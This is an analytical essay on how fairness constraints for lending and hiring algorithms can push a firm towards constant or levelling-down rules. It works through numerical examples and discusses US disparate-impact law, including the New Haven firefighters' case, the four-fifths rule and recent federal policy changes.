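Ben-Porat and colleagues use the refuse-everyone rule to show that the bank always has a permitted option, but they also show why a profit-seeking bank will seldom choose it. Without a fairness constraint, the bank has a preferred approval rate for each group, and its profit from that group never rises as the rate moves further from the preferred one in either direction. Demographic parity requires a single rate for both groups, so the most profitable shared rate lies between the two preferred rates, which are 50% and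 80% for the 200 applicants. The bank would refuse everyone only if it already wanted to refuse everyone in one of the groups. The same holds for equal opportunity, except that the rates are approval rates among repayers.

This answers the practical complaint better than the conceptual one. A defender has to concede that demographic parity is not a full account of fairness, and that a regulator who finds a gap of zero has learned only that the lender is within the limit. That seems right, and it does little to weaken the defence if the regulator never claimed more. An applicant whose file the lender never opened still has a complaint, but addressing it requires a different rule.

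The reply also assumes that a lender within the limit can still use what it knows about applicants, which is not always true.

### Eight hundred applicants

Pinzón and colleagues constructed a small population in which the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity is to approve everyone. Here is that population scaled up to 800 loan applicants.

| Group and band | People | Chance of repaying | Expected to repay |
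|---|---|---|---|
| A, stronger | 200 | 0.80 | 160 |
| A, weaker | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| B, stronger | 100 | 0.75 | 75 |
| B, weaker | 300 | 0.45 | 135 |

1. With no limit, the lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above one half, which leaves out only B's weaker band. It is right about the 385 approved people who repay and the 165 refused people who would not. That makes 550 correct decisions out of 800, or 68.75%.
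2. The lender has now approved all 310 repayers in group A but only 75 of the 210 in group B, or 36%. Equal opportunity requires it to close this gap of 64 points.
3. Raising B's share by one point means approving 2.1 more repayers, and so about 4.7 more people from the weaker band. Each approval loses 0.1 of a correct decision, so a point costs 0.47.
4. Lowering A's share by one point means turning away 3.1 repayers, and so about 4.1 people from A's weaker band. Each refusal loses half a correct decision, so a point costs 2.07.
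5. Approving people in group B is always cheaper. The lender closes the whole gap this way, which means approving all 300 people in B's weaker band.

By then it has approved everybody. It is right about the 520 people who repay, an accuracy of 65%, and no rule that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate. Approving everyone is also the best rule under equalised odds, because equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity and any constant rule satisfies it. The same holds under demographic parity, because refusing anyone in group A reduces accuracy at least five times as much as approving someone in B's weaker band.

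Nobody loses a loan here, and 300 people gain one, but the lender could make the same decisions without any information about the applicants. The loss of accuracy is modest in this population, but it can be larger. In another example from the same paper, group A makes up 77% of the population, and everyone in it has an 89% chance of success. In group B, some people have an 86% chance and a slightly larger number have a 27% chance. Refusing only the people with a 27% chance is right about 87% of the time. The best rule under equal opportunity again approves everyone and is right about 81% of the time, and nearly three quarters of the additional people it approves will fail.

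### When this can happen

Pinzón and his co-authors prove that such populations exist for almost any kind of record a lender might hold, as long as the records can differ at all, though this does not mean they are common. The proof builds a population from three blocks of people, as in the 77% example, and uses the fact that accuracy and the gap both change in proportion to the number of people approved in each block. With suitable sizes and chances, approving fewer than everyone while preserving equal opportunity always lowers accuracy.

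The result depends on uncertainty about who will repay. If a lender's records showed exactly who would repay, the lender could be right every time and still satisfy equal opportunity. When one of two people with identical records may repay and the other default, the most accurate rule has to refuse some people who would have repaid, and it may refuse far more of them in one group than in another.

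The theorem also covers only exact equality. With any tolerance above zero, a lender can do better than approving everyone by using its unregulated rule for a few randomly chosen applicants and approving the rest. With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender with 800 applicants can use its unregulated rule for about 16% of them. Its accuracy rises only to 65.6%, which recovers little of the lost accuracy.

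If each group contains some people with a better than even chance of a positive outcome and some with a worse than even chance, a rule that satisfies equal opportunity exactly can be more accurate than either approving everyone or rejecting everyone. The proof starts from whichever of those two constant rules is more accurate.

- If that is refusing everyone, the lender approves a few people with better than even chances in each group, in numbers that give the same share of repayers a loan.
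- If it is approving everyone, the lender refuses a few people with worse than even chances in each group, again keeping the shares equal.

Either way, the changes make the lender right more often. The 200 applicants meet this condition, but the 800 do not, because nobody in group A has a worse than even chance of repaying and so every refusal there lowers accuracy. The same proof works for a lender that cares about profit, with its break-even point in place of one half.

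Better information can therefore help, but it may need to be information about the better-off group. Suppose new data lets the lender divide A's weaker band into 160 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 40 with a 15% chance, so that the average is still 75%. The lender can now refuse those 40, along with about nine people from B's weaker band, and still satisfy equal opportunity. Its accuracy rises from 65% to 68.6%.

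Coarse information can make a constant predictor the best fair rule. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2023), in *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity*, altered the Adult dataset on Americans' incomes. They kept the six most relevant columns, reduced each to a yes or a no, and randomly cut the rate of positive outcomes by 30% for both sexes. In the altered data, the most accurate rule under equal opportunity predicts that nobody earns more than $50,000. Each step treated men and women the same, but an equal cut can push one group's chance of a high income below 50%, where predicting a low income becomes more accurate. Women with a 65% chance, for example, would drop to 45.5%.

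They conclude that real datasets should avoid the problem if the inputs are informative enough about the outcome. This is more reassuring for a bank with detailed records than for a firm that sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions. They also describe the populations where the problem arises as heavily tilted towards one group from the start. In the 2021 paper they left open whether such a population must itself be unfair in some sense. They thought that, if so, this would be a further argument for equal opportunity.

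### Privacy, causes and missing information

Earlier work had found the same conflict when the algorithm must also satisfy *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no single person's record changes its output much. Rachel Cummings and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for some populations, a learning algorithm that satisfies both differential privacy and equal opportunity cannot be more accurate than a constant predictor. Sushant Agarwal extended this to every population and to approximate equal opportunity in a 2020 master's thesis, and pointed out an apparent error in the earlier proof, though not in its conclusion.

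Roughly, the privacy guarantee means that any rule the algorithm might produce from one set of records has some small probability of being produced from any other. If its output must always be fair, every rule it could produce has to be fair in every possible population, and only constant rules are. Pinzón and his co-authors reach their result without a privacy guarantee. Their lender knows the population exactly, and still no fair rule is more accurate than a constant one.

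Some definitions of fairness allow only constant rules. *Path-specific fairness* forbids race to affect a decision through particular causal paths, such as the school someone attended. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that, in some common settings, a college can satisfy one version of it only by admitting every applicant with the same probability, however well prepared they are. If it has places for a quarter of them, it must choose by lottery. The reply about the lender's own aim doesn't help here, because the definition permits no better rule for the college to use.

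Restricting a predictor's inputs can also make it constant. Ben-Porat and his co-authors imagine a characteristic that is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. They note, for example, that having children is associated with more time at work for men and less for women. Suppose that in each of two equal-sized groups, the half with the favourable sign has a 2/3 chance of repaying and the other half has a 1/3 chance, and that the bank breaks even at a 3/5 chance. A bank that knows each applicant's group lends to the better half of both. If the law forbids it to use group membership, every applicant appears to have a 1/2 chance of repaying, so it lends to nobody. Both groups and the bank are worse off, although the law places no limit on outcomes.

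### Equality that helps nobody

A lender can close the gap between groups by approving everyone, which raises the lower group's approval rate, or by refusing everyone, which is *levelling down*. Philosophers have long argued about whether equality achieved by levelling down has any value.

In *Equality or Priority?* (1991), Parfit distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. *Telic* egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. *Deontic* egalitarians object to inequality that comes from unjust treatment. Lang, in *Levelling down revisited*, explains that Parfit aimed his levelling-down objection at the telic view. If everyone with good sight went blind, inequality between the blind and the sighted would disappear. A telic egalitarian has to say that this would be in one way a change for the better, even though it would be worse for some people and better for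 no one. Parfit found this hard to believe. He thought much of the appeal of equality could be explained without that implication by a view that gives benefits more weight the worse off their recipients are.

Most egalitarians also care about people's welfare, so they can answer that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall. Parfit (2012) thought this missed the point, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect, and questions the objection's assumption that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. He thinks other ideals conflict with this assumption too. If the wicked end up happier than saints, many people would find something bad in that, even if nobody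 is worse off for it.

A regulator with a hard constraint cannot easily use the "worse overall" answer. Demographic parity with no tolerance permits refusing all 200 applicants and forbids the unregulated rule, and welfare is never weighed against the constraint. The deontic view offers a better defence, because it holds that the regulator is limiting what a lender may do to people, not claiming that a town with no loans is better. But this defence works only if the gap comes from some kind of unjust treatment, and the regulator has to argue that for each market.

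### Levelling down by default

Mittelstadt and his co-authors accuse researchers in fair machine learning of adopting telic egalitarianism without noticing, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Developers measure unfairness as a gap between two numbers, and that gap also closes when the higher number falls.

The main example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. The hospital can first have the program flag borderline black patients it would have called low-risk, which finds more cancers but produces more false alarms. Eventually there are too many false alarms to go further, and a gap remains. The hospital can then close it by reclassifying some white patients from high-risk to low-risk, but more cancers go undetected and no black patient is better off.

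Maximising accuracy pushes a developer towards this, because equalising rates usually loses the least accuracy when borderline decisions change in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Among the 200 applicants, lowering group A's rate alone lost the least accuracy.

Mittelstadt and his co-authors tested two widely used toolkits on the examples in their own user guides. They tried three fairness measures with Fairlearn, which includes the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues. Each time, Fairlearn closed the gap partly by raising the worse-off group and partly by lowering the better-off one. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 did the same, and some of IBM's other sample code failed to improve fairness even on its own training data. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods found fewer true cases in every group.

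These tests show that the better-off group usually loses, but the other group gains, so the loss is not necessarily pointless. Whether it was necessary depends on what the system hands out. A hospital with a fixed number of scans can give more to one group only by giving fewer to the other. A program that only flags patients has no such limit, and could have flagged more patients in one group without changing the white patients' results. Standard reports give the gap between the two groups' rates but not the rates themselves, so readers can't tell these cases apart. Asking firms to report both rates would be an easy improvement.

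Mittelstadt and his co-authors accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. Colleges that spend lavishly on men's football probably cannot afford to match that spending for every women's team, so equality may require them to cut the football budget. They doubt that this justification often applies to predictions, because an accurate diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another.

### Three repairs

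A regulator could add a condition that rules out useless or harmful ways of complying. The table shows how three such conditions would affect the 200 applicants.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity alone | 50 | 50 | 74.5% |
| Demographic parity, with accuracy of at least 70% | 50 | 50 | 74.5% |
| Approval rate of at least 65% in each group | 80 | 65 | 73.0% |
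| Demographic parity, and neither group's rate may fall | 80 | 80 | 68.5% |

An *accuracy floor* is the weakest of the three, though it is the obvious answer to a firm that refuses everyone. It does not help with a rare cancer, where a constant predictor is already 99% accurate, unless the regulator sets it as a margin above the best constant. It can also leave a firm with no lawful rule. The lender with 800 applicants, for example, could not satisfy equal opportunity exactly and also be right more than 65% of the time. A floor also does not prevent levelling down, which is often the most accurate way to comply. In the table, a floor of 70% permits the rule that takes 30 loans from group A and forbids the one that gives 30 more to group B.

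Mittelstadt and his co-authors prefer *minimum rates*. Each group must have at least a given approval rate, or at least a given share of its cancers found, so lowering another group's rate doesn't help the firm comply. On the Adult dataset, raising the minimum increased women's rate of positive decisions until it matched men's, and after that both rose together. This lost more accuracy than ordinary demographic parity for the same degree of equality. They also tried giving women the rate they would have had under demographic parity while leaving men's unchanged, which was more accurate than demographic parity but left a gap. The results come from one dataset, and the rules were tested on the same data used to fit them, so the size of the accuracy losses may differ elsewhere.

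The cheaper version is a useful test of what demographic parity achieves. Among the 200 applicants, it is the same as the unregulated rule, because parity gives group B no extra loans.

Minimum rates do not limit the gap between groups, so they will not satisfy someone who thinks unequal rates are wrong in themselves. A minimum approval rate can also push loans onto people who are unlikely to repay. To reach 65% in group B, the lender has to approve 15 people from the bottom band, and only about three of them will repay. Requiring the lender to approve a minimum share of good borrowers would be better in principle, but in this population it would reach the same people, because everyone more likely to repay already has a loan.

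The third repair forbids lowering either group's approval rate below its unregulated level. This answers the levelling-down objection, and when loans are unlimited some rule always satisfies it, because the lender can approve everyone. In this example, it lowers accuracy by six points more than parity alone does, and 24 of the 30 new borrowers would default. With a fixed number of jobs or college places, the condition makes any improvement for one group impossible, because every extra place for one group comes from the other. It also protects whatever advantage the better-off group had before, deserved or not. Someone also has to establish what rates the firm would have chosen without regulation, and the firm has a reason to understate them.

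Minimum rates seem the best of the three for services like screening, where helping one person does not deprive another and missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. The case for them is less clear for loans, because an approval can harm the borrower. None of the three suits situations with a fixed number of places, where the regulator has to decide openly how much one group should give up for the other.

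### A firm that would rather stop

This analysis assumes that the firm keeps making decisions and wants them to be accurate, but a bank wants profit. Suppose the bank facing the 800 applicants earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses two on a default. With no fairness limit, it makes the same 500 loans as before, because everyone it approves has at least a 75% chance of repaying, and it expects to earn 155 units.

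Under equal opportunity, the lender would now lose 40 units by approving everyone. The most profitable way to comply is to keep group B's 100 loans and cut group A's from 400 to about 138, which earns 80 units. With the same population and fairness rule, the lender maximising accuracy gave 300 more people a loan, while the lender maximising profit withdraws about 262 loans and adds none.

If running the loan programme also has fixed costs of 100 units, the bank's surplus of 55 becomes a loss of 20. The bank will then close the programme, and every gap will be zero. Ben-Porat and colleagues' result that the bank keeps lending does not cover this case, because their model has no fixed costs.

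A firm or public body may also stop offering a service for reasons other than money. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed all of them. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson*, partly on the ground that the city had no duty to run pools. The closure met demographic parity exactly. The reply that an organisation's own aim will steer it towards a useful rule fails here, because the city preferred closing the pools to desegregating them.

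Closing a service does not always have that meaning. Benton County, Oregon, faced a lawsuit to stop it from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, and it suspended licences for everyone until the courts settled the law. Mittelstadt and his co-authors count this as a defensible case of levelling down because it was temporary and many gay and lesbian residents saw it as support. An auditor who looked only at approval rates could not tell Benton County from Jackson. To stop a city or a bank from withdrawing a service altogether, a regulator would have to require it to provide the service, a much heavier demand than a limit on how it chooses among applicants.

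## The New Haven firefighters' exam and the four-fifths rule: a constraint with exceptions

In 2004 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of two promotion exams in its fire department and promoted nobody. Firefighters sued and won in the Supreme Court, although Jackson had won there after closing its swimming pools to everyone. Jackson's black residents had relied on the Constitution, while the firefighters also relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Title VII limits practices that produce unequal results between groups, and it also forbids employers to treat people differently because of their race. New Haven broke that ban while trying to respect the limit on unequal results.

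### Pass rates on two exams

The four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Guidelines in 1978 together with the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission.

New Haven examined 77 candidates for lieutenant and 41 for captain in late 2003. The counts in the table come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

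| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58% | 1 |
| Lieutenant, black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64% | 1 |
| Captain, black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

Every minority ratio is far below 0.8, and the firefighters who sued did not dispute that the gap was large enough to support a claim against the city.

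The captain exam also shows how rough the measure is. Two more passes among the eight black candidates would have raised their ratio from 0.59 to 0.98. If every white and black candidate had the same 58% chance of passing, the black candidates' ratio would still fall below 0.8 in about 28% of exams of this size. Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a large gap that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and they may act on a gap smaller than one fifth if it is significant.

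The ratio also depends on which decision the employer measures. The city charter required New Haven to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers still on the list. With eight vacancies for lieutenant, ten people were eligible for immediate promotion, all of them white. With seven vacancies for captain, nine were eligible, seven of them white and two Hispanic. The ratio of eligibility rates for black candidates was therefore zero on both exams. For Hispanic candidates for captain it was 0.89 (two of eight, against seven of 25), which meets the four-fifths rule, although the ratio of their pass rates does not.

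In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot excuse a test with unequal pass rates by balancing the results at a later stage. Black candidates had passed a written test less often than white candidates but were eventually promoted at a higher rate. The Court reasoned that Title VII protects the individuals whom the test shut out.

### After a failing ratio

The Supreme Court created the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company had required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs, though neither predicted job performance and both excluded black workers more often than white workers. The Court held that Title VII prohibits such barriers even if the employer intended no discrimination. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a claim now has three steps.

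1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that serves its needs with less disparity.

A failing ratio helps the worker with the first step only. The Guidelines describe three ways for an employer to meet the second step. The employer can show that scores predict performance on the job, which is close to what accuracy measures. It can also show that the test samples the work itself, or that the test measures a trait the job demands. New Haven's consultants based their exams on the work itself. They interviewed officers, rode along with them, sent questionnaires to most of them, and drew every written question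 from approved manuals and procedures.

Under a hard constraint at 0.8, a firm may use only rules with a ratio of at least 0.8. Title VII also permits rules with a lower ratio if they serve the job and no equally good rule has a smaller disparity. The most accurate rule for the 200 loan applicants has a ratio of 0.625. If the same three steps applied to that lender, it could defend the rule by pointing out that the people it approves are likely to repay. A challenger would then need an equally accurate rule with a smaller gap. No such rule exists, because closing each point of the gap loses at least 0.1 points of accuracy, so the lender would keep the whole 30-point gap.

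The third step does catch a badly built rule. Suppose the lender had refused everyone in group B's middle band because it had little data on them. The rule's accuracy would fall to 74.5% and its ratio to 0.25, and a challenger could point to the 77.5% rule, which is better on both measures.

A lot therefore depends on how good the alternative must be. If it may be half a point less accurate, a challenger could make the lender close five points of the gap. American lenders face the same question when they look for less discriminatory versions of their own models. In employment law, the question is whether an alternative must serve the employer's needs equally well or just well enough, and the Justice Department took a strict position on that in 2026.

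### A city that promoted nobody

New Haven paid Industrial/Organizational Solutions, an Illinois company that designs exams for police and fire departments, $100,000 for the two tests. Under the firefighters' union contract, a written exam counted for 60% of the score and an oral exam for 40%. The company deliberately interviewed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters about the job so that the questions would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Each oral panel of three had two minority members. Candidates got a reading list and three months to study. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 to buy the books and have a neighbour read them onto tape, and studied eight to 13 hours a day.

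Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the exam results, and others threatened to sue if it did not. The Civil Service Board, which had to decide whether to certify the results, met five times. An expert from a competing test company, who had not studied the exams at length, told the board that the adverse impact was relatively high. The disparity had surprised him a little, though he said some of it was fairly typical of other tests. He suggested that an "assessment center", where candidates act out real situations, might serve the city better, but he also called the exams reasonably good and thought certifying the results might be the board's best option. A retired fire captain found the questions relevant. A professor who studies race and testing, and who had declined to look at the exams, said that any test would have produced a disparity. One board member stood aside and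 the others split two against two, so the board did not certify the results.

Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The trial judge ruled for the city, reasoning that the decision was not based on race because all the candidates had taken the same test and "nobody was promoted". In effect, the judge accepted a constant predictor as a legal defence. The promotion rate was zero in every group, both overall and among capable candidates, so there were no gaps between groups.

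The Supreme Court reversed the ruling by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that all the evidence showed the city had rejected the results because the higher-scoring candidates were white. Unless the city had some further justification, that was discrimination because of race, even though no candidate of any race was promoted.

New Haven compared two rules, promoting by exam score and promoting nobody. Neither rule uses race, but the city chose between them by looking at the racial make-up of the results, and for the majority this was enough to make the choice a racial one. The lender in the first section can always comply by refusing everyone, but New Haven could not choose to promote nobody once it had seen the scores.

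Avoiding liability for unequal results might justify a race-based choice like New Haven's, and the Supreme Court majority borrowed a test from constitutional law to decide when it does. Before an employer takes race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability, it needs a *strong basis in evidence* that it would be liable if it did nothing. A failing four-fifths ratio falls far short of this, because it supports only the first step of a claim. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparity.

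The city argued that it had three alternatives.

- It could have counted the written exam for 30% and the oral exam for 70%, which would have put black candidates in line for the open posts. The majority found no evidence that the 60/40 split was arbitrary, or that the other weights would identify qualified officers equally well.
- It could have treated candidates with nearly equal scores as tied, which would have widened the pool for each vacancy. The majority held that doing this after seeing the results, in order to help minority candidates, would have been an illegal adjustment of scores.
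- It could have used an assessment centre. The evidence for this came from a few stray remarks, and other testimony indicated that the city could not have used one for that round of promotions.

The city had weakened its position by never asking for the technical report that its contract provided for, which would have been the natural place to look for defects in the exams.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the dissent for four justices. She sympathised with the firefighters who had studied, but said they had no vested right to promotion and that the city had promoted nobody else instead. In her view, an employer that drops a test once its racial effect becomes clear does not discriminate if it has reasonable cause to believe the test would fail the business-necessity standard. She thought New Haven had such cause, because the 60/40 split between the written and oral exams came from an old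 union contract and nobody had asked whether it identified good officers. Neighbouring Bridgeport had given the oral exam more weight and had promoted more minority officers. She also thought the majority had left out the history, including that in the early 1970s black and Hispanic people made up 30% of New Haven's population but 3.6% of its firefighters.

The two standards differ mainly in how sure an employer must be before it acts. Ginsburg would let it act on reasonable doubt about the test. The majority requires something close to proof of the employer's own wrongdoing, which few employers will want to gather. The majority is more persuasive about timing, since people had spent months preparing under announced rules. But its standard is awkward for a city that discovers late that its test is poor and must still use it to decide promotions.

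Kennedy told New Haven that if black firefighters now sued over the exams, the city could defend itself by pointing to the liability it would have faced for discarding the results. A black firefighter, Michael Briscoe, did sue, arguing that the 60/40 weighting was arbitrary. In 2011 a federal appeals court let his case go ahead despite that assurance.

Read broadly, the ruling could make constrained optimisation unlawful, because a developer who trains a model under a fairness constraint computes the gap between groups for many possible rules and rejects some because their gap is too large. But Kennedy wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The law professor Pauline Kim concluded in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that a firm whose audit finds a disparity may still change the model for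 future applicants. That seems the more natural reading of the case, and it would allow a firm to look for a fairer model but not to cancel a round of decisions because of the race of the people selected.

### The adjustment that Congress banned

The most accurate way to meet demographic parity or equal opportunity is usually a separate cut-off for each group, as the credit-score example showed. American employers used to do something similar. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to firms, encouraged state offices to report aptitude scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group. An employer that hired everyone above the 60th percentile would hire 40% of each group, so a single cut-off on the percentiles amounted to a separate cut-off for each group on the original scores.

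A committee of the National Academy of Sciences supported score adjustment in 1989, partly because an imperfect test wrongly rejects capable minority workers more often than capable white ones. Equal opportunity, the fairness criterion that Hardt and his co-authors named in 2016, addresses the same concern. But Congress disagreed with the committee, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

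Congress attached no business-necessity exception to this ban on separate cut-offs. In American hiring, the ban is therefore a hard constraint, unlike the limit on unequal results, which has exceptions.

To see how the ban affects an employer that wants to satisfy the four-fifths rule, suppose the 200 applicants are competing for 130 jobs, and the percentage in each band is an applicant's chance of doing the job well. An employer that hires the best candidates takes everyone in the top two bands, 80 people from group A and 50 from group B. To raise the ratio from 0.625 to 0.8 without changing the number of jobs, it must hire about 72 from A and 58 from B.

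With separate cut-offs, about eight people in A's middle band lose their places to eight people in B's bottom band. If the employer may look only at the bands, it has to treat A and B alike within each band. The middle band contains 30 people from each group, so hiring more or fewer of them does not affect the difference between the groups. The employer can narrow that difference only by hiring fewer people from the top band and more from the bottom. It ends up rejecting 18 of the 70 strongest candidates and hiring 18 of the 70 weakest, all chosen by lot.

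The employer could also take a route in between, by favouring people who have a trait unrelated to the job. Suppose it records such a trait, and 80% of group B and 20% of group A have it in every band.

| Rule for 130 jobs | Hired from A | Hired from B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80 | 50 | 77.5% |
| Ratio of 0.8, separate cut-offs | 72 | 58 | 74.4% |
| Ratio of 0.8, using the bands and the trait | 72 | 58 | 73.1% |
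| Ratio of 0.8, using the bands only | 72 | 58 | 64.8% |

The trait recovers most of the lost accuracy because it correlates with group membership, but the match is imperfect. About 11 people in the middle band lose their jobs because they lack the trait, including two from group B, which the constraint is meant to help. About 11 people in the bottom band gain jobs because they have it, including one from group A.

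In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) studied training methods that use group membership to build a model but withhold it when the model makes decisions, so that the model appears to treat everyone alike. They proved that a separate cut-off for each group gives the best accuracy for any required impact ratio. If the remaining variables reveal group membership completely, the model treats people as unequally as separate cut-offs would, but less openly. If they reveal it only partly, the model reorders people within each group according to characteristics that do not matter for the job.

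Their main illustration is a simulated firm that hires on work experience, which the women have less of on average. The firm's records also include hair length, and a method of this kind learns to reward long hair, so women with short hair lose out and men with long hair benefit. The researchers saw a similar pattern in real applications to a graduate programme in computer science, where the method harmed some women whose files were unlike those of other women.

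They conclude that the better way to reduce a disparity is to use the protected characteristic openly. On accuracy and on fairness between individuals, this is hard to dispute, but it is little use to an American employer because Congress banned the open method. An employer can still drop requirements that predict nothing, as Griggs required of Duke Power, or collect better information about people it knows little about. Either step can narrow a gap without anybody's group affecting their score, but neither guarantees a ratio of 0.8.

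### Washington turns against the doctrine

Justice Antonin Scalia joined the Ricci majority but added that the Court had only postponed the harder question of whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The federal government has since raised the same doubts.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory from their enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from the rules for organisations that receive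 federal money, as the National Law Review reported in *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). The transport and education departments and the Federal Trade Commission made their own withdrawals in 2026.

The fullest statement of the government's case is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office is part of the Justice Department and advises the executive branch on the law. It wrote the opinion at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The office's lawyers argue as follows.

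1. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer is exposed to a claim.
2. An employer that wants to be safe will watch the racial results of its decisions and change them until the numbers look right.
3. Changing a decision for that reason is intentional discrimination against the people who lose by it.
4. The government may not discriminate by race, so it may not push employers into doing so either.

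New Haven is the main example. The city discriminated even though it had no strong reason to expect to lose a disparate-impact case.

The example of the 130 jobs gives some support to the second step. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 lowers accuracy by about three points if the employer uses race and by almost 13 if it uses only the bands. An employer that feels it must reach 0.8 has a strong motive to use race in secret, or to find a trait that serves as a proxy for it. But an employer feels that pressure only if it doubts its defence. If it trusts its evidence that the test is job-related, it can leave the ratio at 0.625.

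The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the Guidelines make the defence too expensive to rely on. An employer that wants to show that its test predicts performance has to document 34 items that the Guidelines call essential, and the other two methods require 19 and 25. This is a reasonable complaint, and the agencies could have met it by shortening the list. The office goes much further and reinterprets the statute, with three changes:

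- The employer has to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
- The worker has to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- The worker has to prove that an alternative would be equally effective, counting its cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

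On this reading, a disparity matters only as evidence of hidden intent. An employer that refuses a fairer rule that would serve the business equally well probably wanted the disparity, but if the fairer rule is slightly worse for the business, the employer probably had ordinary business reasons for refusing it. Fairness then only decides between rules that serve the business equally well, whereas a hard constraint puts fairness first.

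The office is also stricter than Kennedy was about fairness by design. Its lawyers hold, relying partly on a justice's dissent, that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the motive is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a firm that retrained a hiring model to narrow a racial gap would be at legal risk, whatever variables the model used.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that Title VII already forbids the conduct the office fears, since New Haven lost its case. They can add that the office does not estimate how many employers adjust their decisions by race, and argues instead from New Haven and from legal principle. Their clearest reply is based on Griggs, since an employer can drop a useless diploma requirement without considering any applicant's race or losing anything it needs.

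Another objection is that a search for intent may find nothing when decisions are automated. The lender in the section on Broward County, whose records omit most of group B's repayers, would refuse the whole group without anyone intending to. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan on the grounds that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. If a disparity counts only as evidence of what an employer wanted, a careless firm with a biased model is mostly safe. That is a serious gap, though Congress could close it with a rule about negligence instead of one about group rates.

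### What remains of the four-fifths rule

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains. The measure is a final rule, according to the Society for Human Resource Management's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda had projected an effective date in January 2027. The agency had said that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. They therefore formally remain in place elsewhere in the government, but the Justice Department considers them unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations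 in July.

On the same day, the EEOC also voted to end its 1966 requirement that large companies report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Lucas argues that some companies used the figures to favour women and minorities, and that the agency can still subpoena data when it investigates. Kotagal replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The reports could not establish a violation, because they recorded who worked at a company and not whom it had rejected, but investigators often looked at them first.

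Employers cannot ignore the ratio yet. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not have the force of law, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the lawyer Christopher Patrick points out in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Courts never depended on the four-fifths rule alone. Many ask whether a gap exceeds about two standard deviations, meaning that chance would rarely produce it. By a simple version of that test, the gap between white and black pass rates in New Haven was 1.9 standard deviations on the lieutenant exam and 1.3 on the captain exam, both below the threshold, but pooling the two exams gives 2.4, which exceeds it. Giving up the 0.8 threshold would leave employers with a measure that is harder to calculate and no less sensitive to how the data are grouped.

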